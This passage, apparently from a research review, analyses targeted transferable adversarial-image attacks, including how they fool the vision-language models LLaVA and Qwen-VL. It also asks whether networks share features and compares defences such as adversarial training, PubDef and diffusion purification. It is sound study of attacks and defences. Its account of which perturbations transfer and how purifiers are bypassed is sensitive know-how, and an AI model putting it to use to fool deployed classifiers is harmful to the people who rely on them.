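Even the Logit attack's figure may be too low. In the benchmark, it reached the target on its own surrogate in only 57.2% of cases, while Yang and colleagues measured 95.7% and 99.6% on their surrogates. A 300-step iterative attack should rarely fail on a network whose gradients it uses.

Such differences between papers are common. TTP's success rate from ResNet-50 to ViT was 33.1% in the GAKer tests and 8.0% in the benchmark. The two tests may have used different target classes. Wang and colleagues also point to newer published ResNet weights, which are more robust because they come from training with stronger data augmentation, and to some researchers' practice of testing altered pictures without saving them as ordinary image files. Saving rounds every pixel to a whole number, which can weaken the attack. These choices can change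 a success rate by more than most of the gains credited to a new description of the target.

### Asking LLaVA and Qwen-VL about the picture

The yes-or-no questions in *Any Target Can be Offense* also covered known classes, with three different wordings. The shares of "yes" answers from the two vision-language models were:

| Pictures | ResNet-50 surrogate, Qwen-VL | ResNet-50 surrogate, LLaVA | DenseNet-121 surrogate, Qwen-VL | DenseNet-121 surrogate, LLaVA | VGG-19 surrogate, Qwen-VL | VGG-19 surrogate, LLaVA |
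|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10.3% | 7.4% | 10.3% | 7.4% | 10.3% | 7.4% |
| C-GSP | 36.6% | 34.4% | 31.1% | 29.8% | 28.9% | 31.0% |
| ESMA | 70.5% | 66.1% | 41.7% | 31.1% | 54.0% | 45.8% |
| GAKer | 73.6% | 73.4% | 63.1% | 72.0% | 42.5% | 44.9% |

GAKer again leads ESMA by a large margin only when DenseNet-121 is the source model. It leads by 3 and 7 points with ResNet-50 and trails with VGG-19. The vision-language results therefore follow the same pattern as those for ordinary classifiers and show no separate benefit from the photograph.

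The results also show that the attack succeeds much more easily on these questions than on classification. With ResNet-50 as the source model, GAKer made CLIP classify images as the target class in 20.1% of cases, while LLaVA, which processes images through a CLIP encoder, answered "yes" in 73.4%. The two tests may have used different versions of CLIP, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

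As with unknown classes, the models often still detected the original subject. With ResNet-50 as the source model, Qwen-VL answered that the original class was absent from 50.1% of ESMA's pictures and 35.2% of GAKer's. If every answer was a clear yes or no, Qwen-VL reported both the target and the original in at least 38% of GAKer's pictures and at least 20% of ESMA's. This could explain why GAKer, with ResNet-50 as the source, beat ESMA on questions about the target but did slightly worse on classifiers, which can return only one class.

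A perturbation might also make a model answer "yes" more often whatever class the question names. Asking about a class that is neither the original nor the target would test for this, but the paper reports no such control. C-GSP's results on unknown classes partly substitute for this control, because its perturbations contain almost no evidence for those targets. These perturbations raised the rate of "yes" answers by only 4 to 7 points over unaltered images, so most of GAKer's much larger increase seems to come from evidence for the chosen target.

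An open-ended question is a harder test because the model has to name the target without a hint. In March 2024, the GAKer team asked GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, to describe several altered pictures in one sentence. In the published examples, it described the target, such as a totem pole where the original picture showed a horse. The paper doesn't report how often this worked or run the same test on ESMA or C-GSP, so a label-conditioned generator might have done just as well.

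## Do different models share the features these attacks rely on?

GAKer and CD-MTA train on the surrogate's features, but the attacker wants to change what the victim computes. If f stands for the surrogate's features and g for the victim's, these generators lower

D(f(x′), f(x_t))

and the attacker assumes that this also lowers

D(g(x′), g(x_t))

where x′ is the altered picture and x_t the target photograph. The two networks don't need to compute the same numbers. They only need to agree roughly on which pictures are close together, but they have to agree on altered pictures as well as ordinary ones. Label-conditioned generators need less, because the victim's score for the target only has to rise along with the surrogate's, through whatever features.

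The assumption can fail, as it did when Sabour and colleagues tried their feature-matched pictures on other networks.

### Fragile features in the training data

The best-known argument for shared features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call any function that turns a picture into a number a feature. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature h is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

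average of y · h(x) > 0

A useful feature is also robust if its average correlation with the correct label stays positive after an attacker has made the most damaging small change to every picture. A dog's floppy ears might give a robust feature, while a faint texture common in dog photographs might give a useful but non-robust one. Ordinary training rewards both kinds equally. Two networks that learn from similar data should therefore pick up similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that changes those features should fool both.

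To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures with apparently wrong labels:

1. Take a training picture and choose a target class.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes a standard classifier report the target.
3. Label the altered picture as the target.
4. Train a new network on these pictures, then test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

In one version the target was random. In the other it depended on the true class, so that every dog might become a "cat". These are the accuracies on unaltered pictures, where Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes:

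| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, one fixed target per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because everything a person can see in those pictures points to the wrong class, yet the network classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must have contained information about the target class that also applies to real pictures of it.

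Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures is a small sample, but this is the result we would expect if the models shared fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They cite perturbations that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer between models. A network trained on pictures with these perturbations learned nothing useful about real pictures.

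The argument explains why attacks transfer, but not how often targeted attacks should. When the target class is "owl", two networks can share some fragile owl features but differ in enough others that the victim network classifies the image as a hawk.

Models may also share fewer features if they learned in different ways. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one set of pictures containing only the features of a standard classifier, which look like noise, and another containing only those of a robust classifier. They trained several kinds of network on each set and measured how useful the learned features were for classification, as a share of what the same kind of network achieves after training on ordinary pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures, features learned from the noise-like pictures scored 65% for a network trained with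 labels but only 14% for a diffusion model. Features learned from the robust pictures scored 88% and 86%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and they report that adversarial examples hardly transfer between networks trained in different ways.

This result calls for caution because a generator's patterns may be less fragile than the features in this test. TTP transferred well to ordinary classifiers when its surrogate was MoCo, which had learned without labels. The test also took its features from a classifier trained with labels, which could favour networks of that kind, but this is a weaker reason for caution because the robust features came from such a classifier too and carried over well.

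### Perturbations that other networks recognise

Yang and colleagues tested more directly whether classifiers agree about a generator's patterns. They took C-GSP's perturbations for 1,000 pictures, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and stretched each one to the full range of pixel values:

new value = (change + 16) × 255 / 32

When the perturbation is turned into a picture, a change of −16 becomes 0, no change becomes mid-grey, and a change of +8 becomes 191. Other classifiers then received these pictures without the original photographs. Their mean confidence in the target class was 0.46 for DenseNet-201, 0.44 for Inception-v4 and 0.35 for ResNet-152. For an iterative attack with momentum, it was below 0.01.

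Three networks that weren't used to train the generator therefore classified its patterns as the target class. Yang and colleagues suggest, cautiously, that classifiers trained on the same data use similar features for the same class. This is good evidence that a pattern learned from one ImageNet classifier can lead another to predict the same class. It is weaker evidence for the assumption behind GAKer and CD-MTA, because C-GSP takes a label as input and trains on class scores. The stretched patterns also have eight times the contrast they have in an attack, where the victim model receives them added to a photograph.

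The result doesn't hold equally for all generators, since other networks recognised few of CGNC's perturbations in the similar test by Chen and colleagues.

### Slightly robust surrogates

If networks share robust features more than fragile ones, attacks made with a surrogate that ignores the most fragile features should transfer better. Adversarial training produces such a surrogate by training it on pictures that an attacker has altered within some limit. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) used versions of ResNet-50 trained with different limits on the Euclidean length of the change. The best surrogate for attacking convolutional networks had a limit of only 0.1, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, changing every pixel value by the full attack budget of 16 out of 255 gives a length of about 24 on that scale.

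They ran the Logit attack for 300 steps on 1,000 pictures, each with a different target class. They also ran a feature attack, which moved 990 source pictures towards each of ten target photographs by matching the surrogate's features just before its last layer. For that attack, they measured the cosine similarity between the victim's features for the altered picture and for the target photograph, which is nearly a direct test of whether the two models share features.

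| Victim | Logit success, standard surrogate | Logit success, slightly robust surrogate | Feature similarity, standard surrogate | Feature similarity, slightly robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 0.53 | 0.59 |

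The slightly robust surrogate did better on both measures in every row. Springer and colleagues conclude that its features overlap with those of every network they tested, while the features of two standard networks may overlap little. Surrogates with much higher limits did worse than the slightly robust one. At a limit of 5, the similarity on VGG-16 fell back to 0.33. They attribute this to very robust networks not using some features that ordinary networks still use.

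The paper gives no similarities for unaltered pictures, so changes within a row are more informative than comparisons between victim models. CLIP's 0.53 probably looks high because any two photographs have fairly similar CLIP features, given that the Logit attack from the same surrogate almost never fooled CLIP.

EfficientNet-B4 and ViT also show that an attack on class scores doesn't need a close match in features. Their similarities with the standard surrogate were almost equal, yet the Logit attack succeeded ten times as often on EfficientNet-B4 as on ViT. Moving a few features that strongly affect the target's score may be enough. The low similarities are a bigger problem for GAKer, because it matches features at the same point in an ordinary ResNet-50. They would help explain its losses on transformers and why CD-MTA did better with a middle layer. However, these similarities come from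 an iterative attack, and a generator's might be higher.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, offer a different explanation for the success of slightly robust surrogates. They measure two properties:

- Smoothness: how slowly the gradient of the surrogate's loss changes as the picture changes.
- Gradient similarity: the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's for the same picture.

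A perturbation made on a smooth surrogate depends less on the exact point where the attacker computed the gradient. Raising the perturbation limit in adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, but it also makes its gradients less similar to the victim's. Transfer improves at first because of the smoothness, then declines because of the gradient mismatch. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch arises because the altered training images no longer look like samples of the original data. Methods that smooth the surrogate without altering its training images gave even better transfer in their tests.

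By this account, attacks made on a slightly robust surrogate could transfer better even if its gradients were less similar to the victim's. This is consistent with the similarities that Springer and colleagues measured, because gradient similarity concerns the first small step from a clean picture, and their attack takes 300 steps. A higher success rate alone can't show that two networks share more features, because a smoother surrogate could also produce it.

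Slightly robust surrogates are now common in this research, and other methods can still improve the attacks that use them. Zeng and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained with a limit of 0.01 to attack Swin, a transformer. The Logit attack succeeded in 23.2% of cases, which rose to 41.6% when they added their method of attacking separate blocks of the picture.

### Two networks with the same outputs and different features

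The strongest argument against relying on shared features is mathematical. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that two networks can give the same output for every picture and still respond differently to the same change in their features.

Suppose one network computes two features, round eyes and then feathers, and uses the first as its score for "owl". A second network computes the same features in the opposite order and uses the second as its score. Both networks give a score of 3 to a picture with values of 3 for round eyes and 2 for feathers. If an attacker adds 1 to the first feature inside each network, the first network's score rises to 4, but the second network's stays at 3 because its first feature is feathers.

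In general, let the first network have H features φ(x) and the score

w · φ(x)

where w is a vector of weights. Let the second have the features Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same score for every picture. Now add a vector δ to the features of each. The first network's score rises by w · δ and the second's by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

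For a δ of fixed length, the first score rises most if δ points in the direction of w. The transfer ratio R is the rise in the second network divided by the rise in the first. With this best δ, the length of δ cancels and

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

If Q is a rotation, Qw has the same length as w, so R is the cosine of the angle between them. (Rotations here include reflections, such as swapping two features.)

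For a random rotation, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction. R is then one coordinate of a random vector of length 1 in H dimensions. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1 and none is special, so the average of R² is 1/H. For large H, R is close to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/H, and its average size is

average of |R| ≈ √(2 / (πH))

With H = 512 this is 0.035, so the attack's effect on the second network is about 3.5% of its original effect, and half the time it is in the wrong direction.

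In Gupta and colleagues' formula, the size of the harm is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of features, H, so going from 512 features to 2,048 halves it to 0.018. They write that the harm falls exponentially, but their formula shows a slower decline. The chance of a large ratio does fall exponentially. With 512 features, the chance that |R| reaches 0.2 is less than one in 10,000.

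They also tested the idea on real classifiers. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, identical except for the random seed, until each reached about 95% accuracy. They then took 20 pictures of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make networks assign all of them to a chosen class. In some runs they added the perturbation to the pixels, and in others to the features at one of four layers. They optimised it on one, three, five or seven of the networks and tested it on others.

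Pixel perturbations worked on new networks about as often as on the original ones, or slightly less often. Feature perturbations were just as effective on the original networks but mostly failed on new ones. Those at the earliest layer occasionally transferred somewhat, perhaps because the networks differ least there. Making the perturbations larger or optimising them over more networks did not help.

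The contrast is clear, but the pixel result is weak evidence about the small budgets used in this literature. The limits ranged from 0.25 to 1, and if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit was about four times the usual budget of 16/255.

### Changing pixels instead of features

This result doesn't rule out attacks like GAKer, because Gupta and colleagues tested something different: adding the same vector to the features of both networks. GAKer, CD-MTA and the other feature-space attacks described earlier change the pixels, and each network then computes its own features from the altered picture. The surrogate's features are used to score that picture during training, and GAKer also uses them to describe the target to the generator, but the victim never receives them. Gupta and colleagues would call all of these data-space attacks.

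A rotation does no harm to such an attack. If a and b are the surrogate's features for the altered picture and the target photograph, the victim's are Q⁻¹a and Q⁻¹b. A rotation leaves lengths and dot products unchanged:

(Q⁻¹a) · (Q⁻¹b) = a · b

The cosine similarity is therefore the same in both networks. In the earlier example of GAKer's loss, the altered picture had the features (4, 3) and the owl had (3, 4), with a similarity of 0.96. A quarter turn changes these to (−3, 4) and (−4, 3), but the similarity is still 0.96. Euclidean distance doesn't change either. A generator that matches the surrogate's features would therefore also match the victim's, even though almost no single feature means the same thing in both networks.

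Real networks probably differ by more than a rotation. Suppose the victim's features are A f(x), where A is an invertible matrix that may also stretch some directions more than others. Let σ_max be the most that A stretches any vector and σ_min the least. Then

‖A f(x′) − A f(x_t)‖ / ‖A f(x_t)‖ ≤ (σ_max / σ_min) · ‖f(x′) − f(x_t)‖ / ‖f(x_t)‖

because A can stretch the mismatch by at most σ_max and must stretch the target's features by at least σ_min. The ratio σ_max / σ_min is the condition number of A. It is 1 for a rotation.

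For example, suppose the surrogate's features are (0, 10) for the target and (1, 10) for the altered picture. The mismatch is 10% of the target's length, and the cosine similarity is 0.995. If the victim's first feature is ten times as large as the surrogate's and the second is the same, the victim's features are (0, 10) and (10, 10). The mismatch is then 100%, and the similarity is 0.71.

A perfect match in the surrogate would also be perfect in the victim, whatever the condition number, but a small pixel budget always leaves some mismatch. Sabour and colleagues reduced the distance to 12% of its starting value, so a condition number a little over 8 could, in the worst case, undo all of the attack's progress. This worst case may be realistic, because minimizing a Euclidean loss does little to correct features that are small in the surrogate, and those features could be large in the victim.

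All of this assumes that some fixed map connects the two networks' features, even for altered pictures. Gupta and colleagues include this assumption in their theorem. Their networks agree on every possible input, so pixel attacks transfer perfectly by definition. Real classifiers agree on most photographs but often disagree on altered ones, as the Logit attack's poor transfer from Inception-v3 showed.

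The measurements by Springer and colleagues suggest that the features of the standard ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B4 are not related by a simple rotation. If they were, the altered pictures would be as similar to their targets in the victim as in the surrogate. The similarity in the victim averaged 0.09, and it is unlikely to have been about as low in the surrogate after 300 steps of optimisation on the surrogate's features.

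A direct test would be to fit the best matrix A on ordinary photographs and then check how well it predicts the victim's features for photographs altered by a generator. None of these papers reports such a test. If the predictions held up, the condition number of A would show how much mismatch the attacker can tolerate.

### Does measured similarity predict transfer?

Researchers have tried a simpler approach, which is to measure how similar two networks are on ordinary pictures and see whether attacks transfer better between similar ones. The usual measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). It starts with a table K of the dot products between one network's features for every pair of pictures, and a table L of the same for the other network. After centring the features, it computes

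CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) · tr(LL))

where tr(KL) multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional. A rotation doesn't change dot products, so the two networks in the theorem would score 1.

CKA does detect what networks learn. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 had similar features by this measure, and both differed from untrained networks. It is less certain that CKA detects what matters for an attack. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) tests whether two networks ignore the same changes to a picture, which is closer to what an attacker needs to know. CKA was high for all similarly trained networks, even when they ignored few of the same changes.

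Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared 20 convolutional networks and 14 attacks. They found no attack whose success correlated consistently across the networks with CKA, a measure of network similarity. They saw signs of a correlation for AlexNet, VGG and DenseNet models but none for ResNet or RegNet models. Even for AlexNet, some of the strongest correlations came from success rates that differed by only 7 percentage points. A second similarity score, which compares only layers at similar depths, did no better.

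A decision tree appeared more successful, predicting the success of black-box attacks and of the Carlini–Wagner attacks from the similarity score and the number of layers in each network, with an error close to zero. But these attacks succeeded 92% to 94% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so guessing the average every time would give a mean squared error of only about 0.001. The tree also used the layer counts, so its accuracy isn't good evidence that similarity predicts transfer.

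Targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks transferred in 93% of cases, while attacks succeeded on their source networks only 87% of the time on average. Targeted attacks in other studies transfer far less often, so these rates may measure something other than whether the attack produced the chosen class.

Cox and Bunzel (2025) nevertheless base a testing procedure on CKA in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*. They advise organisations to test a new model with attacks from at least one very similar surrogate and one very different one, and suggest thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35. They write that the earlier work demonstrated CKA's effectiveness for estimating black-box success rates, but the results of that work don't support so strong a claim. Using varied surrogates is still sensible, even if CKA is a poor predictor of which one is most dangerous.

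Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, found a moderate correlation of 0.56 between attack success and a different measure of feature similarity, which would account for about 31% of the variation. They compressed the surrogate's features for a set of pictures into a low-dimensional map, placed the victim's features on the same map, and measured how far apart the two sets of points were. The test used five convolutional networks and a one-step untargeted attack, so it is weak evidence about targeted generators. The measure also depends on the order and direction of the features, so it could rate a network and a copy with rotated features as very different, although pixel attacks transfer perfectly between them.

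These weak results show that similarity on ordinary pictures, averaged over many features, is a poor substitute for measuring how the victim's features respond to an attack. Shared features may still be important.

### Are networks becoming more alike?

Feature-based attacks could become more effective if networks represent images more similarly as they grow. Gupta and colleagues describe a debate over whether this happens. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) holds that the internal representations of larger models are converging. The other possibility is that networks with different starting weights, architectures and training goals end up with incompatible features. Bansal and colleagues (2021) called convergence the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after the idea that all happy families are alike, and incompatibility the "snowflake" scenario, because all snowflakes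 are different.

Small experiments provide some evidence that different models learn similar features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* found that wider networks had more similar features, with CKA approaching 1 as width increased. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) found that different architectures also became more similar as the perturbation limit in adversarial training rose, up to a limit of 5. Yet a ResNet-50 trained with that limit was a poor source of attacks on ordinary networks, so robust networks may resemble each other without resembling the models an attacker wants to fool.

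Gupta and colleagues suggest that convergence might eventually allow a single attack on features to work on every model. Their theorem shows that a high CKA score would not be enough, since two networks with a score of 1 can have a transfer ratio of 0.035. An attack that adds a vector to the features transfers only if each feature means the same thing in both networks.

A generator that changes pixels could benefit from much looser convergence, because it wouldn't matter if one network's features were rotated relative to another's. The networks would still have to respond similarly to altered images, and the evidence for convergence described here comes mostly from ordinary images.

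## Which defences work against these attacks?

A defence can make a targeted attack fail even though the classifier still mislabels the image. If a generator alters a photograph of a cat to make the victim model label it "owl", and the model labels it "hawk", the attack has failed but the label is still wrong. Most tests of these generators count only how often the model outputs the target class, so a low success rate doesn't mean that the model classified the images correctly.

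### Training on adversarial examples

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ max L(x′ᵢ, yᵢ; θ), with ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε

where the maximum is over every altered version x′ᵢ of picture i within the limit ε. At each step, the algorithm attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked pictures correctly. The limit can apply to the largest change in any pixel value or to the Euclidean length of the whole change.

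The two stages can alternate because, under the conditions of Danskin's theorem, the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. The algorithm can therefore find the worst picture, hold it fixed and update the weights as usual. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, but the procedure works well in practice.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained ResNet-50 with several limits. They used three attack steps per picture, each with its own forward and backward pass, so a training step took roughly four times as much computation as an ordinary one. The networks also became less accurate on unaltered ImageNet pictures as the limit rose:

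| Per-pixel limit, out of 255 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.8% | 73.7% | 72.1% | 69.1% | 63.9% | 54.5% |

Accuracy was 62.8% when the perturbation's Euclidean norm was limited to 3, and 56.1% when it was limited to 5. Wider networks lost less accuracy. A ResNet-50 of twice the usual width kept 60.8% accuracy when each pixel could change by at most 8.

Gonçalves and colleagues tested CD-MTA and GAKer on two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks from this collection. The targets were the 800 unknown ImageNet classes.

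| Generator | Surrogate | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Trained with a Euclidean limit | Trained with a per-pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-MTA | VGG-19 | 30.03% | 3.12% | 0.15% |
| CD-MTA | DenseNet-121 | 44.11% | 13.72% | 0.56% |
| GAKer | VGG-19 | 11.05% | 0.16% | 0.01% |
| GAKer | DenseNet-121 | 23.10% | 0.13% | 0.00% |

Adversarial training stopped GAKer completely, reducing its success rates to about the 0.1% expected by chance or below. The per-pixel version of this training also stopped nearly all of CD-MTA's attacks, while the Euclidean version let through up to a third of those that worked on the ordinary network. No other defence in these tests was nearly as effective. But the results cover only unknown classes, on which generators are weakest, so they don't show how many attacks on known classes would succeed.

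### An attack larger than the training limit

Both networks resisted changes larger than any they had trained on. Gonçalves and colleagues don't give the two networks' training limits, but the largest in the collection are 8 per pixel value and a Euclidean length of 5. A budget of 16 per pixel value is twice the first limit, and a change that uses all of it has a Euclidean length of about 24, nearly five times the second.

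These numbers may also explain why the per-pixel version did better. A per-pixel limit of 4 allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to about 6, and a limit of 8 allows up to about 12. Training with either limit could therefore have included larger changes than training with a Euclidean limit of 5, and changes spread over the whole picture, like those a generator makes.

Some of the protection from adversarial training probably comes from the attacker's choice of surrogate. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate for seven untargeted attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with a budget of 4. The attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time on the surrogate but caused errors at most 2.2% of the time on the robust network. A simple iterative attack with full access to the robust network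 caused errors 32.2% of the time.

An attacker could therefore try training a generator against a public robust network. Gonçalves and colleagues used only ordinary surrogates, so their results may overstate how well adversarial training defends against such an attacker.

Adversarial training has also improved since 2020. In the same experiments, the full-access attack caused errors in 14.2% of cases on a robust ConvNeXt network published in 2025, less than half the rate for the older ResNet-50.

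Defenders may hardly need protection from targeted transfer attacks when the perturbation budget is small. With a budget of 4, the strongest of the seven attacks reached its target 95.0% of the time on its own surrogate, but only 0.3% of the time on average on three other undefended networks. With a budget of 16, its average on those three networks was 11.7%. A trained generator might do better at a budget of 4, but in this literature robust networks matter most at budgets larger than those they were trained to resist.

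### "Robust" networks that were not trained to stop attacks

Several of the victim models that these papers call robust were trained without adversarial examples, using methods that were not designed to stop an attacker. Some were trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet repainted in the textures of artworks, which encourages a network to rely on shape. Another was trained with AugMix, which mixes randomly distorted copies of each picture to prepare a network for poor image quality.

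The table shows success rates on four such ResNet-50 networks. The 2D-TGAF figures are for eight known classes and the CD-MTA figures are for unknown classes, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

| Training pictures | 2D-TGAF from ResNet-152 | CD-MTA from DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised only | 38.1% | 21.9% |
| Stylised and ordinary | 84.5% | 35.5% |
| Stylised and ordinary, then fine-tuned | 88.5% | 33.9% |
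| AugMix | 68.6% | 29.8% |

2D-TGAF succeeded about as often on the fine-tuned network as on an ordinary DenseNet-121, where its success rate was 87.9%. Training only on stylised pictures gave some protection, perhaps because such a network ignores much of the texture that a perturbation adds.

Liu and colleagues group these four networks with two older adversarially trained ones and conclude that 2D-TGAF effectively bypasses the defences of adversarially robust networks. With ResNet-152 as the source model, its average success rate was 69.9% on the four and 30.2% on the two. An average over all six therefore mostly reflects success on the four, which have no defence against attacks.

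### Training on examples from other models

A defender can also use other networks to generate the adversarial examples for training. The older form of this defence, ensemble adversarial training, adds images that a one-step attack has altered to fool several fixed models. The tests of GAKer used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and included three networks trained this way, as well as an Inception-v3 trained on one-step attacks against itself.

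| Victim | C-GSP, known classes | GAKer, known classes | GAKer, unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception-v3 | 24.1% | 34.3% | 5.9% |
| Inception-v3, attacks on itself | 29.2% | 35.7% | 6.0% |
| Inception-v3, three models | 26.2% | 29.6% | 4.1% |
| Inception-v3, four models | 24.9% | 23.7% | 3.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, several models | 21.7% | 25.3% | 3.2% |

The Inception-v3 trained on attacks against itself was no harder to fool than the ordinary one. Using four models reduced GAKer's success rate on known classes by about a third but did not reduce C-GSP's. One likely reason is that one-step attacks are weak, so the networks learned to resist only easy examples. The protection also depends on the generator. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, 2D-TGAF's success rate dropped from 62.6% on an ordinary Inception-v3 to 27.7% on an adversarially trained one.

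Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, developed a stronger version for defenders who expect attackers to start from public models. It works as follows:

1. Sort the public models into groups by training method: ordinary training, adversarial training with a per-pixel limit, adversarial training with a Euclidean limit, and training for resistance to blur and other corruption.
2. Choose one model from each group. For ImageNet, they left out the Euclidean group because few such models were public.
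3. Use an iterative attack on each chosen model to alter the training pictures, and store the results.
4. Train a new network on the ordinary and the stored pictures.

The stored pictures don't depend on the new network, so the defender makes them only once. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 passes through the data with PubDef take as much computation as 26 passes of adversarial training, about half the usual amount.

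They tested the result against 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack methods, and reported accuracy under the most damaging one. For ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained network of the same design | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef trained on only three of the 264 combinations and lost less than 2 points of ordinary accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferable perturbations share a simple structure, so that learning to resist a few protects against many. The choice of groups mattered more than the number of models. On CIFAR-10, using all 24 public models improved accuracy under attack by only about 1 point, while leaving out the Euclidean or the corruption group reduced it by about 30.

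All 11 attack methods were untargeted and optimised each picture separately. PubDef also assumes that the attacker can't train a neural network, which excludes anyone who trains a generator. If a generator's perturbations share the structure that Sitawarin and colleagues suspect, PubDef may stop many of them, but this needs testing. An attacker could train a private surrogate unlike any public model. PubDef works only while its weights stay secret, because an attacker who has them can reduce its accuracy to zero.

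### Cleaning the picture first

Instead of retraining the classifier, a defender can process each picture before classifying it. Smoothing replaces every pixel value with an average or median of its neighbours. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Bit reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels. All three are cheap and work with any classifier, but they do much less than adversarial training. Liu and colleagues measured 2D-TGAF's success on VGG-16 with each of them:

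| Cleaning method | From Inception-v3 | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 65.2% |
| Average smoothing | 36.3% | 51.7% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| Median smoothing | 45.2% | 59.1% |
| JPEG, quality 65 | 37.9% | 53.5% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 55.9% | 61.2% |
| Reduction to 4 bits | 51.9% | 48.6% |
| Reduction to 6 bits | 70.3% | 64.5% |

The best defence halved the success rate of attacks generated using Inception-v3, but none stopped more than about a quarter of those generated using ResNet-152. A defence's effect also depends on the victim model. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the success rate of CGNC attacks generated using Inception-v3 by about 18 percentage points on VGG-16, but by only 4 points on DenseNet-121 in a separate test.

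Bit reduction does little against these attacks. With six bits, each pixel has 64 possible values about 4 apart on the 0–255 scale, so rounding moves a value by at most 2 and barely affects a change of 16. With four bits, the 16 possible values are 17 apart. Rounding then removes many small changes but enlarges others to 17, which makes the perturbation noisier without removing it.

Smoothing and JPEG compression work best against fine noise. C-GSP and CD-MTA already smooth their output during training, so their perturbations have to work without much fine detail, which leaves less for further smoothing to remove.

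A learned denoiser can in principle remove broader patterns as well. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) is a network trained to clean a picture so that a classifier's late features match those for the original. Most 2D-TGAF attacks still succeeded against HGD, with rates of 83.0% when ResNet-152 was the source model and 70.5% when it was Inception-v3. Liu and colleagues used a different victim model for this test than for the table's first row, so comparing the two doesn't show how much HGD helped.

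### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purifiers make larger changes to the picture. They add random noise to mask the perturbation, then use a diffusion model to remove the noise. Ideally, the result keeps the cat and loses the pattern that made the classifier label it an owl. Some versions run a large network 100 or more times per picture, which is far slower than JPEG compression.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared three simple filters with five diffusion purifiers, two of them from 2025. They started with pictures that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified correctly and measured how many it still got right after cleaning. It got 87% to 89% right after strong smoothing or JPEG compression, and 92% to 98% after diffusion purification.

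The diffusion purifiers also seemed to stop attacks. Under an untargeted attack with a budget of 4, designed without accounting for the purifier, four of the five had error rates of only 5% to 6%. DiffPure's error rate was 6.0% under attack and 4.8% on unaltered images, so the attack added few errors.

This protection largely disappeared when the attack took purification into account. Perturbations prepared with one purifier in place also worked against the others, causing errors in 58% to 91% of cases with diffusion purifiers and 82% to 96% with the simple filters. The attack had no access to these other purifiers and didn't query them.

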